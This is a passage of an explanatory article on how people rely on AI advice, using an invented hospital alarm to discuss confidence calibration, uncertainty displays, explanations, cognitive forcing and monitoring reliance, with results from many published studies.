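The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 6.5 points, or 0.065. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

The direction of a gap doesn't matter. This alarm is overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the third. Its average confidence is 83.5%, only 3.5 points above its accuracy, because the gaps partly cancel out.

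An alarm that gave 80% confidence with every answer would be like the forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day. Its ECE would be 0, but the scores wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The hospital should therefore also calculate the AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.64 for the invented alarm and would be 0.5 if every answer had the same confidence. The hospital should also be cautious about small groups. The last group has only 40 answers, so its gap of 7.5 points could easily be luck.

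Engineers can often correct a model's confidence without retraining it. On the ward, they could display 88% instead of 95%, 75% instead of 80% and 67.5% instead of 60%, then test these numbers on new cases. Isotonic regression does this for models with many confidence levels, assuming only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) applied it to neural networks that predicted rain and loan repayment. The ECE fell from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, and accuracy hardly changed.

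They then divided 150 people in the rain experiment and 175 in the loan experiment among five versions of the system, and showed each person 20 predictions. Participants said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve a loan. Calibration alone made little difference to how closely their answers followed the predictions, or to how much they trusted the model. It may still have improved their decisions, because they followed the calibrated predictions, which were more accurate, about as closely as the uncalibrated ones.

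### When confidence doesn't match correctness

Larger mismatches have clearer effects. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles by themselves.

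Fregosi and colleagues called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. The advice was calibrated for 8 puzzles. For 7 others, it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, and for the remaining 5 the confidence label was medium.

| Result | Calibrated advice | Miscalibrated advice |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after advice | +20 points | +2 points |
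| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Appropriate reliance here is the measure described earlier that depends partly on changes in people's confidence. Conservatism bias is another name for the earlier self-anchoring measure, so a high value means people kept wrong answers despite right advice. Automation bias is the counterpart for wrong advice, and compares how likely people were to give up a right answer with how likely they were to keep it. Judging from the last row, people who were initially wrong adopted right advice roughly 60% of the time when it was labeled high confidence, but only about 20% of the time when it was labeled low confidence.

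These results show that people follow confidence labels, but not how much a hospital would gain from better calibration. A well-calibrated system should be right on 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence, but the low-confidence answers in the calibrated set were always wrong. Trusting the label therefore always worked on that set of puzzles and always failed on the other. Across both sets, the labels were right 8 times and wrong 7 times, so people used them even though they were nearly useless as a guide.

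The puzzles may also explain some of the difference. Everyone saw them in the same order, and each puzzle always had the same advice and label, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend random ordering in future studies.

A cleaner comparison comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photos with advice from an AI that was always 70% accurate. Only its average stated confidence differed between the three groups:

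| Average stated confidence | Gain in accuracy from advice | Participants who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points | 26% |

An error of ten points in either direction thus cost people about 40% of the benefit, and most of them had no idea.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback after each practice task. About three quarters now recognised the mismatch between the AI's confidence and its accuracy. But participants also trusted the AI's predictions less, although these were as accurate as before, and rejected more good advice, so their results did not significantly improve. A hospital that knows its alarm is overconfident should correct the confidence scores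 instead of asking nurses to discount them.

A system's stated confidence can also affect how people see their own ability. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), participants' confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's. NUS Computing's *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* reports that the experiment involved over 270 people and that the effect could persist after the AI was no longer involved. An overconfident alarm might therefore make nurses too sure of themselves even after it is switched off.

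### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

Some researchers have found that people do better when a system overstates its confidence. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) first recorded how people responded to advice on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated. They then trained a model of people's responses and used it to find that making the advice look more confident should make final answers most accurate.

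New participants then saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Among British participants, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. American participants also improved on nearly all of the four tasks.

The exaggeration probably helped because people had been making too little use of an adviser that was more accurate than they were. The advice was right on 90% of paintings and about 87% of cities, while people alone were right on 64% and 71%. Gains were smaller on the other two tasks, where the advice was only 78% accurate. Exaggeration would presumably do harm if the adviser were worse than the user.

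Nizri and colleagues tried a related correction based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities. If people treat a stated 90% as if it were 80%, the system displays 90% when the true chance is 80%. Applying this correction to the calibrated model made people's decisions follow the predictions more closely in both experiments, but the researchers did not show that the decisions improved.

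Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say it is not ready for practical use. Fregosi and colleagues object that in high-stakes work, exaggerated confidence may lead people to accept wrong advice. In practice, a nurse who compares the displayed confidence with the alarm's record will also discover that the figure is false, and will then have good reason to ignore it. She may also use the figure for decisions its designers never considered, such as whether to wake a doctor. If it implies an error rate of 10% when the true rate is 20%, the alarm will be wrong twice as often as she expects.

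An honest way to correct under-reliance is to tell nurses how often they and the alarm are right, and leave the confidence alone.

### Numbers, words and marks on parts of an answer

A calibrated confidence score of 85% can still mislead users who don't know what it refers to. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

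In the main experiment, 5,151 American adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Most versions showed high or low confidence, using a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or an assured or cautious sentence with sources. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Trust was slightly higher with labels than with percentages. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the format made no difference.

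The experiment shows that a low-confidence display may have very little effect, but it can't show which format leads to better decisions because participants only gave their impressions of a screenshot. Most interviewees had said they preferred percentages because they seemed more precise, which is a reason not to choose a format by asking users what they like.

Words are at least as ambiguous as numbers, since people disagree about what "very confident" means. Hedging can also reduce trust in good and bad answers alike. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people accepted fewer answers when the system hedged, but were no more accurate. However, UC Irvine (2025) reports that uncertain phrasing can help users judge how accurate an answer is. Both findings can be true, because users who recognise that an answer is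 doubtful may still not know the right one.

The ward could avoid some of this confusion by stating what the score means: "Of 100 past answers with this score, 88 were right." None of these studies tested that wording, so the hospital should try it on a few nurses first.

A language model's answer may contain several claims, some more doubtful than others, and one score for the whole answer doesn't show which ones are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed uncertainty information helps. They asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and showed them answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, while the others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or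 shading on individual words.

| Display | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading on words made people agree with the AI more often overall, but there was no sign that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw scores for reasoning steps checked less for themselves, clicking links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside sources, but accuracy did not improve.

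The researchers also measured uncertainty differently for each display, asking the model for the scores and basing the shading on the probability it gave each word. A low word probability may just mean that the model could have chosen a synonym. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) points out that users need to know this to interpret the shading correctly.

That study tested uncertainty shading, a standing disclaimer and a third method that left the answer implicit. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), each method reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), participants preferred and trusted a version that colour-coded every phrase by how factual it was likely to be, and they found answers easier to check. These findings concern comfort and effort, but a display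 that people like and trust can still lead them to agree with wrong answers.

### A general accuracy figure or limits for the case at hand

A hospital might instead tell nurses how accurate the alarm is overall, or explain where it tends to fail. The overall figure can't help a nurse decide which of the alarm's answers to reject. In the earlier example, nurses who follow the alarm in all 80 disagreements are right 50 times, while nurses who know that it does badly when patients are walking can be right 60 times.

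Telling people about a system's limits in advance seems to have only a small effect. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* reports an experiment in which 418 people in the UK each judged 15 predictions from a model that screened photographs for skin cancer. Everyone learned the model's overall accuracy and received one of five introductions: no examples, confident examples, unconfident examples, one of each, or one of each plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction.

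Only the introduction with the demonstration had reliably different results from the one without examples, and only in people's ratings of individual predictions. The introduction explained about 3% of the variation in how far these ratings were from the model's actual performance, while the set of 15 predictions explained about 31%. The researchers take this as evidence that experience matters more than instructions.

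That conclusion may be too strong. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves. If people rate good and bad sets similarly, their ratings will be further from the truth for some sets because the sets differ in quality. Participants also never learned which predictions were correct, so it is unsurprising that their trust calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

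The demonstration showed a general weakness, but people had to work out when it applied. An on-screen warning at the right moment, such as "Patient is walking: this alarm is often wrong", would spare nurses that step, although the experiment did not test one.

### When to withhold advice

If an answer is too uncertain, it may be better for the alarm to withhold it and ask the nurse to check the patient. Suppose that following a wrong answer does as much harm as five unnecessary checks, that nurses follow every answer they see, and that a check always finds the right answer. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, showing it does an expected harm equal to 5 × (1 − *p*) checks, and withholding it does the harm of one check. The alarm should therefore show an answer only if *p* is above 80%. In general, the threshold is 1 − (harm of a check / harm of a wrong answer).

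| Stated confidence | Share right | Cost if shown | Cost if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 60 | 100 |
| 80% | 75% | 75 | 60 |
| 60% | 67.5% | 65 | 40 |

The best policy is to show the first group and withhold the other two, for a total loss equivalent to 160 checks. Showing everything or checking every patient would raise the loss to 200. The hospital has to use the actual share of right answers because the second group's stated confidence is exactly at the threshold, but its accuracy is below it.

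The policy withholds half of all answers, which may be more than staff can check. If so, the hospital needs more staff or a better model, because lowering the threshold would only hide the problem. The calculation also depends on reliable checks. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes work by Zhang and colleagues in which displaying confidence did not improve decisions, because people also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. Handing those cases back to a person is useful only if the person can do more than guess, for example by measuring the patient again or asking a colleague.

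Because silence can falsely reassure nurses, an alarm that withholds advice should display something like "No assessment: check this patient". The hospital also should not suppress warnings just because they are uncertain. If a model estimates a 60% chance that a patient is stable, its estimated chance of deterioration is 40%. If missing a deterioration is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is justified whenever the chance of deterioration is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

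### What a language model's stated confidence is worth

A language model will state its confidence as a percentage when asked, but the number is often badly calibrated. Ghosh and Panday (2026) tested four models in 24,000 trials and measured their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Kimi K2 was right only 23.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.726, which would fit an average stated confidence of about 96%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.122 and an accuracy of 75.4%, according to ActuIA. The same article describes a test of 48 models on 300 gastroenterology questions, in which all of them gave poor estimates of their own certainty, regardless of accuracy.

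Choosing the most accurate model does not ensure that its stated confidence is reliable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models using the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated random baseline despite reasonable accuracy. Calibration may also deteriorate after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, according to evidence cited in *Position* (2026).

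AI systems are often overconfident, but not always. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, found that some forecasting agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, were too cautious. A hospital therefore can't correct for overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence score a model gives.

The order of the numbers can still be informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its odds for each. On the 87 that remained after an audit, the AUC was 0.714, meaning that a conjecture it settled had higher stated odds than one it didn't about 71% of the time. The invented alarm's AUC was lower, at 0.64.

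For now, a hospital should treat a language model's stated confidence as a rough guide to which answers to check first. To use it as a probability, the hospital would need to put a few hundred of its own questions to the model, have doctors mark the answers, and correct the stated confidence as with the ward alarm. It would have to repeat this for every new version of the model.

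## Giving explanations and making users think before they accept advice

A nurse can learn from a confidence score how likely an alarm is to be wrong, but not what the mistake might be. Designers hope an explanation will provide that information. If the screen shows that an alarm is based on an oxygen level of 84%, and the nurse sees that the sensor has slipped off the patient's finger, she has good reason to doubt the alarm.

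This works only if the explanation makes the answer easier to check. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* cites earlier research in which people did not engage with explanations that were harder to follow than the task was to do. On the invented ward, examining a patient might take five minutes and remeasuring oxygen one minute, so an explanation that points to the oxygen reading could save the nurse four minutes. Interpreting a chart of how much each of 40 readings contributed to the score might take longer than the examination, and she still wouldn't know whether the patient was ill.

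### Kinds of explanation

| Kind | What the ward alarm might show | What the nurse can check | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature list | "Oxygen and breathing rate raised the score most" | Whether those readings are right | Gives no reason why they matter |
| Similar examples | "Of three past patients with readings like these, two deteriorated" | Whether those patients resemble this one | The model may match patients on something irrelevant |
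| Counterfactual | "With oxygen at 94%, there would be no warning" | Whether a small sensor error could have caused the warning | Offers no reasons in favour of the other answer |
| Free text from a language model | "The patient may have pneumonia, because..." | Each claim against the patient's record | Can be fluent and false |

For images, the feature list is usually a heat map that colours the areas that most influenced the answer. For text, it is usually a set of highlighted words.

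Free text is the easiest kind to read and the hardest to rely on, since a language model can write a plausible argument for almost any answer. (Explanations that someone has written to mislead are a matter for the section on attacks.)

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

In the early studies that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, the AI was more accurate than its users, as *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out. The experiments on fake hotel reviews described earlier are an example. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, even an explanation that taught them nothing.

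Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law school admission questions. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw highlighted words or, for the law school questions, a short written argument.

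On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words supporting that answer reached 88%. No explanation did significantly better than confidence alone on any task, even when an expert had written it. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

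The book reviews were an exception, because when the AI was wrong, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing confidence alone. People rarely made most of the mistakes the AI made on that task, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. Explanations may therefore work best for people who could have caught the error without them.

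Clinicians were no better at using explanations to catch a bad model. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with a model's estimates of whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations and the other 231 did not. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-rays.

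Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians were about 73% accurate by themselves. A reasonably good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. They also tested models trained to be biased, such as one that tended to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not help clinicians recover, even though the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

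A clinician could have caught that error only by seeing a coloured patch over a bone and working out that the model was in effect estimating the patient's age, which is probably harder than diagnosing pneumonia. A sentence such as "This model predicts pneumonia in most patients over 80" would have been much easier to use, but somebody would first have had to discover the bias.

### Cases where explanations helped

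The format of an explanation can matter a lot. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older model. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, each with a short justification. A third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

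| Advice | Gain over no AI | Accuracy of the AI's first choice | Radiologists matched a right diagnosis | Radiologists matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge GPT-4's advice. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with a ranked list, but not when it is compared with a bare diagnosis, since radiologists in those two groups accepted wrong advice about equally often. Those who saw the reasoning gained mainly by following correct advice more often and by receiving more of it, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also made it more accurate. The reasoning had no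 significant advantage when the researchers kept only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, although this also removed many of the cases where help mattered most.

The result for ranked lists is a warning to designers who expect several options to keep people open-minded. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. But the AI's first choice was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and these were not always the same cases, so chance differences between them may also have contributed to the lists' poor result.

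Some users don't want an account of the model's inner workings. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a system to predict cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. Standard explanation methods did not satisfy the clinicians, who came to trust the system when a simple graph let them compare its prediction with their own assessment.

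The study covered nine infants and three clinicians and examined trust rather than accuracy, so the clinicians might have trusted a persuasive but wrong graph just as much. The timing of the predictions may also have mattered. To protect the infants, the team could show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, so the clinicians always had their own opinion to compare it with.

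### Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people as they decide, so that they think before they accept an answer. Doctors use versions of it, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for AI advice, in which people had to answer before they saw the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

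The 199 participants looked at photos of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. The AI identified the ingredient to replace correctly 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient in the photo. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photo could have caught the mistake.

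| Result | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The explanation was easy to check, but people who saw it at once hardly ever did so. Making an explanation easy to check is therefore not enough if users have no reason to check it. Making people think before they accepted the advice recovered somewhat less than half of the accuracy they had lost on these questions, and the three versions of this approach did not differ significantly.

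However, forcing did not improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the table implies that when it was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with simple explanations and 67% with forcing. Forcing seems to have made people reject some correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the simple ones. They trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is another reason not to choose a design by asking nurses what they like.

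Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy mental effort became better at choosing the best replacement when the AI was wrong (from 2% to 11%), while others did not improve significantly (from 3% to 6%). But both groups became much better at finding the ingredient to remove, so the difference between them depends on which part of the task is measured.

A 30-second wait for each warning would take little working time on the invented ward. Its original rule gives 114 warnings per 1,000 patient-days, so the waits would total 57 minutes. The main objection is that half a minute can matter in an emergency. The hospital could instead ask nurses to record their own view of each patient on their four-hourly rounds before the routine score appears, and show urgent warnings immediately.

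### Later tests with language models

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 400 people answered two law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers made wrong about as often as right. One group got ordinary advice. The others got the same advice with a standing reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with an argument that never stated the answer. These are the results for the law school questions:

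| Advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 110% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 127% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 114% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 121% |

As with RAIR and RSR, a sum above 100% suggests that people could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Highlighting and implicit answers mostly made people more cautious about all advice. Only the reminder significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, but not on the jar task. Each person answered only two questions of each type, and the researchers made many comparisons, so the reminder's success could be luck. The researchers expect users to stop noticing a fixed reminder over time, much as nurses stop responding to false alarms.

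When the advice on the jar task left the answer implicit, participants saw the steps of the calculation but had to do the last one themselves. They took almost twice as long over the advice as the ordinary group, relative to the time they spent on their first answer. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, perhaps because some people decided the sum was not worth doing.

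Every participant in this study had to answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. The figures therefore show only the additional effect of the other measures.

### Changing the interface when trust is too high or too low

If explanations lead people to accept more advice and having to think first leads them to accept less, it makes sense to give explanations to people who trust the AI too little and to make those who trust it too much think first. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems, answering before and after seeing the AI's advice. After each problem they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

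These ratings predicted whether doctors then accepted the AI's diagnoses. In cases where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then changed the interface according to trust ratings. At a rating of 4 or below, people saw a few sentences supporting the AI's answer. Above 8, they saw one or two reasons why it might be wrong. The supporting explanations reduced rejection of right advice by 13–31% and improved accuracy by 10–19%. The counter-explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Giving everyone the same explanation all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

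A test with a real language model, the small and now old LLaMA-3.1-8B, gave similar results with 30 people in each group:

| Result | Same interface throughout | Interface adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The effects are large, but the comparison is not fully randomized. People were randomly assigned to an interface but not to a level of trust, and an interface that changes people's decisions can also change who reports low trust ten problems later. The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait before answering, so extra thinking time may explain part of their benefit. A ten-second pause without any explanation did reduce acceptance of wrong advice at high trust. At low trust, a message that the AI was "thinking" did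 not help, and it was untrue, which is a good reason not to copy it.

A hospital would struggle to use this method as it stands. Nurses can't rate their trust after every warning, and when Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's past interactions, they could not reliably detect when it was low or high. Nurses also rarely learn straight away whether a warning was right. High trust can also be justified. If the alarm is much better than a particular nurse at spotting deterioration, listing reasons to doubt it could lead her to ignore true warnings. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the system's actual ability before intervening.

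### Evidence for and against several options

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) thinks the problem is that systems give a recommendation at all. He imagines two friends, Bluster, who always tells you the right decision and then defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Current systems behave like Bluster, and Miller proposes building systems like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

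Miller argues that a recommendation fixes people's attention on one answer, so they accept or reject it without seriously considering the alternatives. Experts, by contrast, tend to use intuition to find a few likely explanations, then look for evidence for or against each one. He also warns against trying to replace intuition with slow, deliberate reasoning, as some advocates of cognitive forcing would like. He cites research in which doctors diagnosed stomach and bowel conditions more accurately by intuition than by working systematically through hypotheses.

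Miller recommends his approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. It therefore doesn't suit an urgent warning on the hypothetical ward, but it could help a doctor work out afterwards why the patient is deteriorating. The system could show the evidence for infection, bleeding and heart failure, and let the doctor choose between them. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that does this for skin cancer, showing the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis of an image.

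One way to measure such evidence is to compare how common a finding is when a hypothesis is true and when it is false:

Weight of evidence = log [P(finding if the hypothesis is true) / P(finding if it is false)]

Suppose that 60% of deteriorating patients with an infection have a fever, compared with 15% of those without one. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm, 1.39, is the weight of a fever as evidence for infection. If 20% of patients with an infection and 60% of the others have a normal white cell count, that finding has a weight of −1.10. The two weights add up to 0.29, which multiplies the odds of infection by about 1.33. If the chance of infection was 50% beforehand, it is now 57%. Adding the weights is valid only if the findings are independent within each group of patients, and symptoms often are not.

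*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used this measure with 302 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, and the model was wrong about six of them. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the answer. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no answer.

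| Result | Answer and its evidence | Evidence without the answer | Evidence for all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing evidence for every option greatly reduced agreement with wrong answers and took no longer. Showing the evidence for an answer while hiding the answer itself worked poorly, because people couldn't tell what the evidence was for and often ignored it.

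The benefit depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. Showing evidence for all options instead of a recommendation reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points and with right answers by 6.6. If the same rates held for a better model, people would lose more correct answers than they gained once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may pick another wrong one. The invented alarm is right 80% of the time, so this approach could make its users less accurate overall, though it might still be worthwhile if it prevents the dangerous errors.

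Evidence can also mislead people. In a follow-up experiment, the evidence for one house clearly favoured a medium price although the true price was high, and everyone who saw evidence for all options chose medium. Removing the recommendation doesn't protect people from a model that has learned the wrong patterns.

### Choosing and testing a measure

A hospital can test each of these measures on past cases by giving it to a random half of the nurses. It should score the nurses' decisions separately for cases where the alarm's advice was right and cases where it was wrong. The advice should be wrong about as often in the test as in real use, because too many wrong answers would favour any measure that makes people cautious.

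| Measure | Error it may reduce | Error or cost it may increase | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the recommended answer | Rejecting right advice | Accepting wrong advice | Acceptance of wrong advice rises too |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Accepting wrong advice | Keeping a wrong first answer | Compare with nurses who see the advice at once, on right and wrong advice |
| Waiting for the advice | Accepting wrong advice | Delay in an emergency | Time from warning to bedside |
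| Asking for the advice | Accepting wrong advice | Missing right advice | How often nurses leave right advice unopened |
| A standing reminder to verify | Both, in one of two tasks | Habit of ignoring reminders | Repeat the test after a few months |
| Leaving the answer implicit | Accepting wrong advice | Ignoring right advice, and more time | Time per case, and right advice left unused |
| Supporting explanations at low trust | Rejecting right advice | Accepting wrong advice if the low trust was deserved | Compare each nurse's trust with the alarm's record |
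| Counter-explanations or a pause at high trust | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice if the high trust was deserved | Compare each nurse's trust with the alarm's record |
| Evidence for and against every option | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | Score separately the cases where the evidence favours a wrong option |
| A ranked list of options | Overlooking a listed option | Overlooking an unlisted one | How often users give a right answer that is not on the list |

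## Tracking reliance after deployment and after a failure

A hospital that tests its measures on past cases learns how nurses respond to the alarm at the time of the test. A year later, the alarm, the patients and the nurses' habits may all have changed, so trust that was well calibrated may no longer be.

### Why calibration decays

When a vendor updates the alarm, nurses' trust still reflects the old version until they have seen enough of the new one, which can take a long time. On the invented ward, the original rule gives 16 true warnings per 1,000 patient-days, so with 30 patients and 30 nurses, each nurse handles a true warning about once every two months.

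The patients can also change. If the ward starts admitting sicker patients, a larger share of the warnings will be true, and a nurse who has learned to doubt most of them will be too sceptical even though the alarm is the same.

A long run of success also makes people check less. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants sorted security alerts with recommendations from an AI system. Over time, some accepted more of the recommendations, spent less time on them, and called their later decisions "obvious". This is partly reasonable, since someone who has checked fifty recommendations and found nothing wrong has little reason to check the next. But once they stop checking, they no longer collect the evidence they would need to notice that the system had got worse.

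Responses to a system may change within a day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* covers 1,700 bowel examinations at a Montreal hospital, about half of them with an AI tool that marks possible growths. It reports that doctors using the tool found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 49.9% of patients in their first three procedures of the day, but in 39.9% later. Without the tool, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. Fatigue from repeated alerts is a plausible explanation for the drop, though the detection rates alone can't show whether doctors had begun to ignore the marks.

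### A monitoring routine

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 healthcare studies, lists shifts in clinicians' reliance among the things a hospital should be able to detect. Only 57 of the studies measured trust, and 41 of those did so by asking people about it. A hospital also needs a record of clinicians' behaviour. The routine below is a practical suggestion, and nobody has validated it as a whole.

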